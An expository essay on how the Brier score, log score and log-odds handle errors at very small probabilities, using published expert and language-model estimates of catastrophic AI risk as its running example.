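# Measuring forecast error at tiny probabilities: scoring estimates of catastrophic AI risk

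## What counts as error in a forecast of a rare catastrophe

A catastrophic-risk forecast gives the probability of a disaster that has not happened yet. In forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), the disaster is usually an event that kills a large share of humanity or permanently takes away its control of the future. Researchers, professional forecasters and, lately, AI systems have produced such forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. An ensemble of four leading AI models gave 0.47% and 6% for the same dates. In an earlier study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger worked through it together. The worried group put the probability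 of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compares the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99% estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe with the view of Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, that it is effectively zero. Many estimates are within a few percentage points of zero but still differ by a factor of ten or more. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, notes that in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) there was a gap of roughly that size between subject experts and superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments.

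Some of the spread in estimates comes from people answering different questions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) explains that "P(doom)" typically means human extinction within this century, while the Forecasting Research Institute counts the death of 10% of the population and Kauk's survey question includes "permanent and severe disempowerment". Suppose instead that two forecasters answer the same question, with the same definition and deadline, and one says 1% while the other says 0.1%. Their answers differ by only 0.9 percentage points, but one is ten times the other. The same forecasts put the chance of no catastrophe at 99% and 99.9%. How bad a mistake is it to give one of these numbers when the other is right?

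The error in a forecast depends on what the forecast is compared with and how the difference is measured. Let q be the forecast, p the true probability it is meant to match, and o the outcome, which equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Logarithms are natural, and lower scores are better.

### Outcomes, true probabilities and rival forecasts

People say "the forecast was off" about three different gaps, and they often slide from one to another.

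The gap between the forecast q and the outcome o is the only one anyone can observe, and only after the event has resolved. A scoring rule is a formula that turns q and o into a penalty. The usual choices are the Brier score, (q − o)², and the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened.

The error most people care about is the gap between the forecast q and the true probability p. A forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is 0.1% has made a mistake whether or not the disaster happens. But p is known only in special settings, such as a fair lottery or a simulation whose designer chose the odds.

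The difference between q and a rival forecast measures only how much they disagree. It can be calculated without knowing anything about the world, and it doesn't show which forecast is nearer the truth. Close agreement can also be weak evidence. Kauk put one question to 241 large language models, and their median answer was 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among the 1,321 human AI researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. However, 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like, and Kauk thinks the models' figure plausibly reflects an average of what people have already written.

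The table shows what the main measures can do. Its lower rows cover log-odds distance, which the discussion of odds below illustrates, and the Itakura–Saito loss, a penalty that depends only on the ratio p/q.

| Measure | Forecast against outcome | Forecast against true probability | Forecast against forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Yes | Yes, through its average excess penalty | Size of the gap only |
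| Log score | Yes | Yes, through its average excess penalty | Size of the gap, which changes with the forecast one treats as the truth |
| Log-odds distance | No: 0 and 1 lie infinitely far from every forecast in between | Yes | Size of the gap only |
| Itakura–Saito loss | Only after some rewriting | Yes | Size of the gap, which changes with the forecast one treats as the truth |

Ranking two forecasters by their track records measures their error against outcomes. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) describes the usual method, which is to score both forecasters on the same list of outcomes, average each one's penalties, and prefer the forecaster with the lower average.

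### Scoring rules under which honesty pays

Some penalty formulas reward a forecaster for announcing a probability she doesn't believe. Suppose she believes the probability is p and announces q. Her expected penalty is p times the penalty for q if the event happens, plus (1 − p) times the penalty for q if it does not. A scoring rule is proper if no announcement gives a lower expected penalty than q = p, and strictly proper if every other announcement gives a higher one. Waghmare and Ziegel credit the meteorologist Glenn Brier with first looking for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, in 1950, and the computer scientist John McCarthy with first stating the condition clearly, in 1956.

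The expected excess loss is the extra penalty a forecaster receives on average for reporting q when the true probability is p. Mathematicians call it a divergence. It connects the outcome column of the table to the true-probability column by converting a rule for scoring outcomes into a measure of how far a forecast is from the true probability.

For the Brier score the proof of propriety takes three lines. The expected penalty is

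p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= q² − 2pq + p

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term comes from the event's uncertainty and does not contain q, so the forecaster cannot change it. The other term is a square, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. Honestly reporting p is therefore the only way to minimize the expected loss, and the expected excess loss from reporting q is (q − p)². Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, reach the same result by setting a derivative to zero. They double the score and flip its sign so that higher is better, but neither change affects which forecast scores best.

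The plain distance |q − o| rewards forecasters for misreporting their beliefs, though it looks just as reasonable as a scoring rule. If our forecaster believes the probability is 1% and reports 1%, her expected penalty is 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0198. If she reports zero, her penalty is 1 in the one case out of a hundred where the event happens and 0 otherwise, so her expected penalty falls almost by half, to 0.0100. Likewise, someone who believes 70% does best by reporting 100%. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a page of teaching notes, sets as an exercise the general result that under absolute loss the best report is 0 for any belief below one half and 1 for any belief above it.

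If the true probability is exactly 1%, the forecaster who says 1% has an expected error of 0.0198 under the plain distance between forecast and outcome, while the one who says 0.1% has about 0.0110. The less accurate forecaster therefore gets the better score, and more data would only make this more certain. The Brier score ranks the two correctly in expectation.

People use improper rules in serious work. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, which runs international contests between earthquake models, has ranked entries with a "parimutuel gambling score". This score treats each probability as a model's stake in a bet on whether an earthquake will strike a given area. Serafini and colleagues proved that the score is improper in general, and found that the direction of its bias depends on which other models are in the contest.

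A proper scoring rule gives the true probability the best score on average, but propriety does not determine how to rank two forecasts that are both wrong. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules will rank them differently even with unlimited data. Serafini and colleagues give an example at the rarity that concerns us, with a true probability of 0.1%, roughly the estimated chance of a sizeable earthquake near L'Aquila in Italy in the days before one struck there in 2009. On average, the Brier score ranks a forecast of zero ahead of any forecast above 0.2%, while the log score gives the zero forecast an infinite expected penalty. Both rules are proper, so the choice between them has to rest on other grounds.

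### Odds and log-odds

Much of the trouble with small probabilities comes from the percentage scale, which squeezes them into a narrow range near zero. Using odds helps. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, q/(1 − q), so a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, with 50% at zero.

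| Probability | Odds | Log-odds | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 | 2.20 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 | 2.40 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 | 2.31 |
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −9.21 | 2.30 |

At small probabilities, each tenfold cut in probability lowers the log-odds by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten. On the log-odds scale, 1% and 0.1% are as far apart as 50% and about 91%.

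Log-odds are the units in which evidence adds up. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, a new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, equal to how much likelier that evidence would be if the event were coming than if it were not. Multiplying the odds by a factor adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. Raising a forecast from 0.1% to 1% takes evidence about ten times likelier if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Evidence of that strength would raise a 50% forecast to about 91%. So dismissing the difference between 0.1% and 1% means dismissing evidence that would nearly settle an even question. Whether the difference should change what anyone does depends on the consequences of acting or not acting, which the log-odds scale leaves out.

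### Calibration needs more than one event

The most familiar test of a forecaster is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 90% chance of snow, it snows on 90% of those days. But a forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of snow every day will also be well calibrated, and those forecasts are useless for planning a trip. Serafini and colleagues therefore list sharpness, how definite the forecasts are, as a separate quality.

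Calibration is also a property of a collection of forecasts. A single event either happens or doesn't, so its observed frequency is 0% or 100%, and neither 1% nor 0.1% can match it. Other ways of comparing the two forecasters also reveal little if the deadline passes without a catastrophe. The forecaster who said 0.1% gave that result a probability of 0.999 and the other gave it 0.99, a ratio of about 1.009, so someone who began by trusting both equally should still trust them almost equally. If the catastrophe happens, the ratio is ten to one in favour of the forecaster who said 1%, but there may be nobody left to calculate it. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) makes the same point about the method of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who taught forecasters to pin down a question, set a deadline and wait. Harford calls this "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the question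 is the death of all humans.

### The true probability of something that happens once

We have not yet said what p is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* lists several everyday probability claims, including a 30% chance of rain tomorrow and a roughly 0.0004 probability that a radium atom decays within a year. The radium figure is a physical chance, a tendency in the atom that would exist even if nobody had studied it. The rain figure is harder to classify because it may describe either the atmosphere or how uncertain the forecaster's data leave the outcome.

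*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) uses a single fair coin to show the difference between a random outcome and one that is settled but unknown. Suppose a forecaster says heads is certain, and heads comes up. If the toss was random, the right forecast was one half, so she forecast poorly and got lucky. If the result was already settled and the one half reflected only everyone else's ignorance, she may have known something the others didn't, which would make her the best forecaster.

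The idea of chance is hard to apply to AI. Whether a catastrophe happens depends on inventions, laws and decisions over decades, and nobody knows how much of that is random in the way radioactive decay is. If none of it is, p is already 0 or 1, and every forecast in between is wrong. For a one-off event, it is more useful to treat p as the degree of confidence that the best use of the available evidence would give. Then p can change from month to month without anyone having made a mistake, and reaching 2050 without a catastrophe would not prove that zero was the right forecast in 2026.

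Making the best use of the evidence includes estimating how likely each scenario is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. If those are the only two possibilities, someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance should forecast about 0.17%, and someone who gives it a 90% chance should forecast about 0.91%. These two people agree on how dangerous each scenario is. Their forecasts differ about fivefold because they disagree about how likely rapid progress is, and evidence about the pace of AI could bring their forecasts closer together.

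The other calculation accounts for doubt about one's own reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that when an expert calculates a tiny risk, the result is the probability of the disaster assuming the argument is sound. If an argument yields 0.1%, there is a 5% chance that it contains a serious flaw, and the risk would be 10% if it did, then the overall risk is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.6%. That is six times the original figure, and most of it comes from the case where the argument is flawed. A small chance of a flaw can multiply a very low forecast in this way, but not a middling one.

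The evidence may not determine a single number. Philosophers disagree over whether a body of evidence justifies exactly one degree of belief or permits several. If it permits several, p is a range, and a forecast is in error only when it falls outside it. If the range for AI catastrophe ran from 0.05% to 2%, neither of our forecasters would be in error.

The best-known sceptics, Narayanan and Kapoor, are more worried about the evidence itself. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that there are only three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it: counting similar past cases, as car insurers do, reasoning from a trusted model, or offering a personal judgement. Estimates of asteroid risk combine the first two, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. For extinction by AI, they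 say, there are no similar cases and no trusted model, which leaves only "feelings dressed up as numbers". Harford quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

Narayanan and Kapoor grant that a unique event may have a probability p, but deny that anyone has grounds for thinking a given forecast q is close to it. They say that this objection is empirical and confined to public policy. They also answer the calculation about flawed arguments. No model can supply the probability that it is itself wrong, they argue, so the 5% in that calculation is another guess. That seems correct, but it counts against a confident 0.1% at least as much as against a confident 10%, and their essay spends far more effort on why forecasts may be too high than on why they may be too low. They defend this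 emphasis by placing the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI development, which is a political view and has no bearing on the size of p.

There is still a case for stating numbers. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which puts the risk above 10% by 2070, argues that numbers convey a best guess better than phrases such as "significant risk" and make disagreement more productive. An anecdote from Narayanan and Kapoor supports this, though they tell it for another purpose. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for estimates about a thousand times lower, a difference that nobody would have noticed if she had left out the number.

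Two models' probabilities can also be tested against each other when many cases have resolved. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) calls individual probabilities "fundamentally unknowable" but shows that two people who agree on the data can settle most of their disagreement about them. They collect the cases in which one model's probabilities are well above the other's and count how many of the events happened. The count cannot match both models, so at least one is wrong on those cases. Its owner can correct it, and the two can repeat the exercise until their models nearly agree. This method can't be used for AI catastrophes, because there are no resolved cases. The alternative is to test forecasters on other events and assume that their skill carries over. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that assumption with the example of a forecaster who has a superb record on elections but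 should not be believed when she announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. A forecaster who shows her reasoning and whose record includes other rare events is more credible, though how much more depends on how people with good records do when the probabilities get small.

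## The Brier score at small probabilities

Most forecasting records are averages of Brier scores, so how much a good record is worth at small probabilities depends partly on how the score treats them. Glenn Brier designed the score for rain forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he observed that forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast would earn a good grade than to analyse the weather, and he wanted a grade they would have no reason to game.

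In his example, rain falls on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who says 30% every time averages 0.21, and one who says 20% every time averages 0.22. (Brier's own figures are 0.42 and 0.44, because he added the squared error for "no rain" to the squared error for "rain".) The difference, 0.01, is the square of the ten-point gap between 20% and 30%. The same holds for any event because, as the proof that the score is proper showed,

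expected excess loss = (p − q)².

This formula depends only on the gap in percentage points between the forecast and the true probability. Forecasting 0.1% when the true probability is 1% gives a penalty of 0.009², or 0.000081. Forecasting 1% when it is 0.1%, or 50.9% when it is 50%, gives the same penalty. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, derives the general result that the penalty for an error of a given size does not depend on the true probability. But on the log-odds scale, the gap between 0.1% and 1% is about 64 times as wide as the gap between 50% and 50.9%.

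### When a forecast of zero wins

The best-known criticism of the score is Jewson's *The problem with the Brier score* (2004). Jewson had in mind people who must choose a forecaster before knowing what decisions they will face, and who therefore need a general measure of quality.

If an event happens one time in ten, a forecaster who always says 0 has an expected Brier score of 0.1, and one who always says 25% has 0.1125. The forecaster who says the event is impossible therefore scores better. Jewson calls that forecast "a disaster" because it rules out an event that keeps happening, whereas the 25% forecast is only somewhat off. He then considers an event with a true probability of 1/1000. A forecast of 0 has an expected excess loss of 0.000001 and a forecast of 1/400 has 0.00000225, so 0 again scores better, although 1/400 is a decent attempt at estimating a very small number.

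Jewson's formula for comparing two constant forecasts shows when a forecast of zero beats a forecast of q. If the true probability is p, the forecast of zero has an excess loss of p² and the forecast of q has an excess loss of (q − p)², so zero does better whenever q is more than twice p. This is because a forecast for a small risk can be only slightly too low but far too high. For a 0.1% risk, the largest possible underestimate is 0.1 percentage points, while an overestimate can be off by many points. A forecaster who says 1% when the truth is 0.1% has 81 times the excess loss of one who says the event cannot happen.

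An ensemble of AI models put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 6%. If the true probability were below 3%, that forecast would get a worse Brier score, on average, than a forecast of zero. The experts estimated the probability at 2%.

The same arithmetic applies when neither forecast is zero. The break-even rate is the true frequency at which two forecasts get the same expected score under a given measure. For the Brier score, it is halfway between the forecasts, so for 1% and 0.1% it is 0.55%. If the true probability is 0.5%, the 0.1% forecast gets the better expected score, even though it is a fifth of the true value and the 1% forecast is only double it.

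Jewson concedes that nobody can prove a score wrong mathematically. He argues instead from intuition, which he thinks works with fractional or logarithmic differences. I find the examples persuasive about choosing between imperfect forecasters, but less so as support for his further claim that the score encourages people to forecast zero.

Someone who believes the probability is 0.1% still does best, on average, by saying 0.1%, but the Brier score gives them little incentive to do so. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". That is right about rain, where saying zero on a day with a 30% chance raises the expected penalty by 0.09 compared with saying 30%. At a true probability of 1/1000, saying zero raises it by only one millionth.

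Jewson proposes replacing the Brier score with the likelihood, which is the probability a forecaster gave to everything that happened and is another form of the log score. He says that in his first example the likelihood ranks the 25% forecast above the zero forecast in every sample, but this is true only of samples in which the event occurs. At the 1/1000 rate in his second example, about 90% of runs of 100 cases contain no event, and in those runs a forecaster who said zero gets a perfect score on both measures.

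### The size of the penalty

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends log-based rules for existential risks because they respond more to differences in accuracy at low probabilities. A common but cruder complaint is that the Brier score cannot distinguish 1% from 0.1%, because the expected penalty for reporting one when the other is true, 0.000081, is practically nothing.

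Multiplying every Brier score by 10,000 is equivalent to writing probabilities as percentages before squaring. If the true probability is 1%, a forecaster who says 1% then averages 99 and one who says 0.1% averages 99.81, an excess loss of 0.81. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, notes that no such rescaling changes the ranking of forecasters. It also doesn't make the better forecaster easier to identify, because the effects of luck grow by the same factor.

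Bickel also shows that on a single yes-or-no question the Brier score and the log score rank all forecasters identically, since both reward whoever gave the higher probability to what happened. Their rankings can differ only when someone adds up penalties from several questions or averages over the possible outcomes of one question, because then the relative sizes of the penalties matter. Under the Brier score, the 1% forecaster's penalty is about 0.0179 lower than the 0.1% forecaster's if the event happens, and 0.000099 higher if it does not. One occurrence therefore offsets about 181 non-occurrences, which again gives the 0.55% break-even rate.

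Small scores also mislead people about skill. A forecaster who gives a probability of zero on a thousand questions, one of which resolves yes, averages 0.001. Someone who says 50% every time averages 0.25. The first record looks much better, but it took no skill. Hoessly shows the same problem with simulated medical data. A model of osteoporosis, which 7% of the people had, scored a median of 0.064 even after he added ten percentage points to its predictions. A model that gave every person's exact probability of smoking, in a group where 26.3% smoked, scored 0.168. The worse model got the better score because its questions were easier, so Brier scores are safe to compare only on the same set of questions.

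### Errors in either direction

Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proves that the Brier score penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally if they miss by the same number of percentage points, whereas the log score penalizes the error on the side nearer 50% less. Under the Brier score, calling a 1% risk 0.1% is exactly as bad as calling it 1.9%, even though the first forecast is too low by a factor of ten and the second is too high by a factor of about two.

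The direction of errors also matters when someone adds forecasts together. Hoessly simulated two forecasters with 1,000 predictions each. One was ten percentage points too high every time, apart from predictions that hit the 100% ceiling, and the other was ten points off in a random direction. Both had a median Brier score of 0.176, but the first forecaster's average prediction was about 9.5 points above the observed frequency, while the second's was about right. Someone who assigns 1% to each of a thousand independent 0.1% risks will expect ten disasters when the true expectation is one, yet this error raises their expected Brier score by only 0.000081 per question.

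### Averaging with ordinary questions

The second real effect is dilution. A forecaster who says 60% when the true probability is 50% makes a mistake most people would call minor, but its expected excess loss is 0.01, about 123 times that of confusing 1% with 0.1%.

Suppose a set of 100 questions covers 99 risks with a true probability of 1% and one event with a true probability of 50%. One forecaster gives the correct probability for all 99 risks but says 60% for the other event. Her total expected excess loss is 0.01. A second forecaster gives the correct 50% for that event but says 0.1% for each of the 99 risks. His total is about 0.008, so he has the better expected score despite underestimating 99 risks by a factor of ten.

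Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, ask what a prudent American president would have done differently if early warnings had raised his probability of a 2020 pandemic from 1% to 10%. Staying at 1% when 10% was right would have worsened his expected Brier score by 0.0081, less than the 0.01 penalty for forecasting 60% on an event with a 50% chance.

The tournaments that made superforecasters famous avoided dilution by leaving out rare events. According to Tetlock and two co-authors, the organisers, who worked for a research agency of the US intelligence community, chose questions about events that experts judged 10% to 90% likely. They wanted to avoid questions that nearly everyone would get right, such as whether a nuclear war would kill more than 100 million people the next day. Over four years and more than 400 questions, the winning programme's average Brier scores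 were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors and comparison groups. These scores are strong evidence of skill at ordinary probabilities, but they contain almost no information about whether anyone can tell 1% from 0.1%. Tetlock and colleagues accept that estimates of extreme risks need different metrics, and they name the log score as one candidate.

Scoring rare questions separately only partly helps. Calling a 5% risk 6% adds 0.0001 to the expected Brier score, more than calling a 0.1% risk 1% does, so the largest risks in the group will still dominate the average.

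### The case for the Brier score

The score's mildness towards extreme forecasts has advantages, because no single penalty can exceed 1. In a record of 100 questions, a forecaster who calls something impossible and then sees it happen adds 0.01 to her average, the same amount, in expectation, as being ten percentage points off on every question. She can recover from that, but not from the infinite penalty she would receive under the log score. Karger and colleagues regard this as a reason to use the log score for existential risks, where a false "impossible" is the mistake they most want to deter. In an ordinary tournament, though, a forecast of zero may come from a typo or a misread question, and an infinite penalty would stop the rest of the record from affecting the average.

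A second argument concerns cases where both forecasts are wrong. The Brier score always gives the better expected score to the forecast closer to the truth in percentage points, while the log score doesn't always do so. Bickel reports that one theorist argued that good rules should reward closeness, and another replied that this requirement was hard to justify. Jewson's example illustrates the property, since zero is closer to the true probability of 1/1000 than 1/400 is.

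The most developed defence of the Brier score comes from the economist Reinhard Selten. His *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (1998) sets out conditions that a good rule should meet and shows that only the quadratic rule, which is the Brier score with its sign flipped and its units changed, meets them all. One condition, neutrality, says that the expected loss from a wrong forecast must stay the same when the forecast and the truth trade places. If one of two rival theories is correct, the other should have the same expected loss whichever of them it is. For probabilities of 1% and 0.1%, the Brier score gives a loss of 0.000081 in both directions, while the loss under the log score depends on which probability is true.

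Selten also objects that the log rule is too sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities, which is the reverse of Jewson's complaint. They agree on the arithmetic, but Jewson thinks a forecaster who says zero has failed badly when the truth is 1/1000, while Selten thinks a good rule should not penalize so small a difference so heavily. Neutrality cannot settle the matter, because it requires only that the expected loss stay the same when the forecast and the true probability are swapped. Accepting the quadratic rule means accepting that mistaking 0.1% for 1% is no worse than mistaking 50% for 50.9%, which is hard to believe when the event is the death of a tenth of humanity.

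Bickel prefers the log score, mainly objecting that the quadratic rule can give a worse score to someone who put more probability on the right answer. But this can happen only with three or more possible answers, not on a yes-or-no question such as whether a catastrophe will occur. Even with four possible answers, the two rules ranked the 1,030 Stanford students whose exams he rescored almost identically by total score, with a correlation of 0.991. However, a student who is unsure among four exam answers seldom has reason to distinguish 1% from 0.1%.

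## The log score and the penalty for near-zero forecasts

The instructors of that Stanford course graded their exams with the log score, the Brier score's main rival. The penalty for a forecast of q is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't, so it depends only on the probability given to what happened. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the rule in a 1951 lecture to the Royal Statistical Society, published as *Rational Decisions* (Good, 1952). He wanted a way to encourage people to estimate probabilities accurately, and he mentioned the rule's connection with information theory.

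| Forecast | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.105 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.0101 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.0010 |
| One in a million | 13.82 | 0.000001 |
| 0 | Infinite | 0 |

Under the log score, a forecast of 0.1% receives a penalty 2.30 larger than a forecast of 1% if the event happens, and 0.009 smaller if it doesn't. Each further tenfold cut in the forecast adds another 2.30 to the penalty if the event happens, while the reduction if it doesn't shrinks towards zero.

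Both numbers are logarithms of the earlier ratios, ten to one if a catastrophe happens and 1.009 to one if the deadline passes without one. The gap between two people's log scores is always the logarithm of this likelihood ratio, the factor by which an onlooker should shift trust from one to the other. Because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying ratios, the gap between two total scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for the whole record, provided each forecast takes earlier results into account. Bickel notes that no other scoring rule is consistent with this way of reweighting experts.

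McCutcheon (2019), in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, explains the penalty as the amount of information the forecaster lacked before the outcome. Someone who gives rain a 50% chance learns one bit, the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question, whether or not it rains. Someone who gives it 25% learns two bits if it rains. If a catastrophe happened, the 0.1% forecaster would learn about ten bits and the 1% forecaster about 6.6. One bit equals 0.69 on the table's scale.

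### What a tenfold error costs on average

If the true probability is p, a forecast of q has an expected penalty of −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives q = p, so the rule is proper. Subtracting the penalty for an accurate forecast leaves

expected excess loss = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which information theorists call the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

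| True probability | Forecast | Excess loss, Brier score | Excess loss, log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.0204 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.0081 | 0.144 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.00000081 | 0.0014 |

Under the log score, the expected penalty for forecasting 60% when the right probability is 50% is only about 1.5 times the penalty for forecasting 0.1% when the right probability is 1%. Under the Brier score, it is 123 times as large. The president who stays at 1% when the right probability of a pandemic is 10% receives the largest penalty in the table under the log score.

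Switching from the Brier score to the log score can reverse rankings. In the earlier set of 99 risks at 1% and one event at 50%, the forecaster who gets every risk right but says 60% for the 50% event has a total excess log loss of 0.02. The forecaster who gets the 50% event right but says 0.1% for every risk has a total of 1.39, almost 70 times as much, although the Brier score ranked him ahead.

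The log score also lowers the break-even rate between forecasts of 1% and 0.1%, from 0.55% under the Brier score to 0.39%. If the true probability is 0.5%, the 1% forecast therefore does better on average under the log score, but the 0.1% forecast does better under the Brier score. With the log score, the 1% forecast's advantage from one occurrence offsets its disadvantage from about 254 non-occurrences.

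Machete proved that the log score penalizes an error towards 50% less than an error of the same number of percentage points away from 50%. The difference is large at small probabilities. If the truth is 1%, a forecast of 0.1% adds 0.0141 to the expected penalty, while a forecast of 1.9% adds only 0.0026. But when errors are compared as ratios, the overestimate is penalized more. A forecast of 10%, a tenfold overestimate, adds five times as much as a forecast of 0.1%, a tenfold underestimate. The overestimate that adds the same penalty as 0.1% is about 3.7%.

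Despite the log score's reputation for sensitivity, its expected penalty for a tenfold error about a rare event is small, because it is proportional to the true probability. Forecasting 0.01% for a 0.1% risk has a tenth of the expected penalty of forecasting 0.1% for a 1% risk, and about the same as forecasting 52.6% for an even chance. McCutcheon uses this to answer Selten's complaint that the rule makes too much of differences between tiny probabilities. He argues that if an outcome has a true probability of one in 100,000 and a forecaster says one in 10 billion, the error matters little on average. The expected excess loss is indeed about 0.0001, half that of forecasting 51% for an even chance. This is a good defence of the log score for coin tosses that might land on edge, but it should worry anyone who wants a large penalty for misjudging extinction risks by a factor of 100,000.

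### Questions with several parts

On a yes-or-no question, every scoring rule depends only on the probability given to what happened, because the two probabilities sum to one. With three or more possible outcomes, the log score is the only proper rule with this property, apart from rescaled versions of itself. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved this in 1966 by assuming that the penalty changes smoothly with the forecast, and McCutcheon shows that the result holds without that assumption.

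He defends the restriction with an experiment in which someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Two forecasters agree that heads has a 70% chance but disagree about how often the die would show a six. The coin lands heads, so nobody rolls the die, but the Brier score over the three possible outcomes still ranks one forecaster above the other.

Combining yes-or-no forecasts creates a similar problem. In another of McCutcheon's examples, one forecaster gives rain a 50% chance in both New York and Tokyo, while a second says one third for New York and 80% for Tokyo, and it rains in both. Adding up the Brier scores city by city puts the second forecaster ahead, with 0.48 against 0.50. Treating the four combinations of wet and dry as a single question puts the first ahead, with 0.75 against 0.84. The log score puts the second ahead either way, with 1.32 against 1.39.

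People often build catastrophe forecasts out of steps. If the catastrophe happens, the log score gives the same total penalty whether the steps are scored separately or as one forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks a disaster needs two things to go wrong, and gives the first a 10% chance and the second a 10% chance if the first happens. If both happen, her log penalties are about 2.30 each and add up to 4.61, the same as for a single forecast of 1%. Her Brier penalties add up to 1.62, against 0.98 for the single forecast.

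### The infinite penalty

McCutcheon thinks it is fair that a forecaster who rules out something that then happens can never recover. Someone who really gave the event no chance would bet against it at any odds and go on losing. Bayes' rule gives another reason. No evidence can raise a probability of zero, so someone who sincerely held one could never learn that the danger was real.

The objections to the log score are mostly practical. Shuford and his colleagues, who proved the theorem that favours it, wondered how anyone could give a student a score of minus infinity. McCutcheon replies that the problem goes away if forecasters avoid literal zeros, since even when an event given a one-in-a-trillion chance happens, the penalty is only about 40 bits. That is 27.6 in natural-log units, four times the penalty for a forecast of 0.1%. His reply is correct, but it weakens the case for the penalty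 as a deterrent. A forecaster who wants to call a catastrophe impossible can write one in a trillion instead, and a long record can offset the penalty if she is wrong.

Errors in recording outcomes are a harder problem. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a single wrongly resolved question can greatly inflate a log score. Suppose a forecaster correctly says one in a million on each of 1,000 questions, but a clerk marks one of them "yes" by mistake. The mistake adds 0.0138 to her average, almost as much as if she had said 0.1% for a 1% risk on every question. If clerks make such mistakes once in 1,000 questions, the forecast that scores best for a 0.1% risk is about 0.2%, because about half of the recorded disasters will be mistakes.

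The log score rewards care with small probabilities more than the Brier score does, but it also gives risk-averse forecasters more reason to overstate them. Bickel found that risk aversion generally distorts reports less under the log score than under the Brier score, except when probabilities are close to 0 or 1, as they are in catastrophe forecasts. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is 0.1% and is mildly risk-averse, with a risk tolerance ten times the difference in reward between a perfect answer and a fifty-fifty one. Bickel's formula then gives a best report of about 0.24% under the log score and 0.15% under the Brier score.

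### Floors and clipping

Almost everyone who uses the log score in practice sets a floor, the lowest probability the scoring will recognise. The blog Decision Science News discusses what to do in laboratory experiments that pay by log score when a participant scores minus infinity. It cites the decision theorist Robert Winkler, who in 1971 treated probabilities below 0.001 as 0.001 when he imposed the penalty. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which concerns the confidence that AI agents report while they work, limits all reports to the range from 0.000001 to 0.999999 before scoring them.

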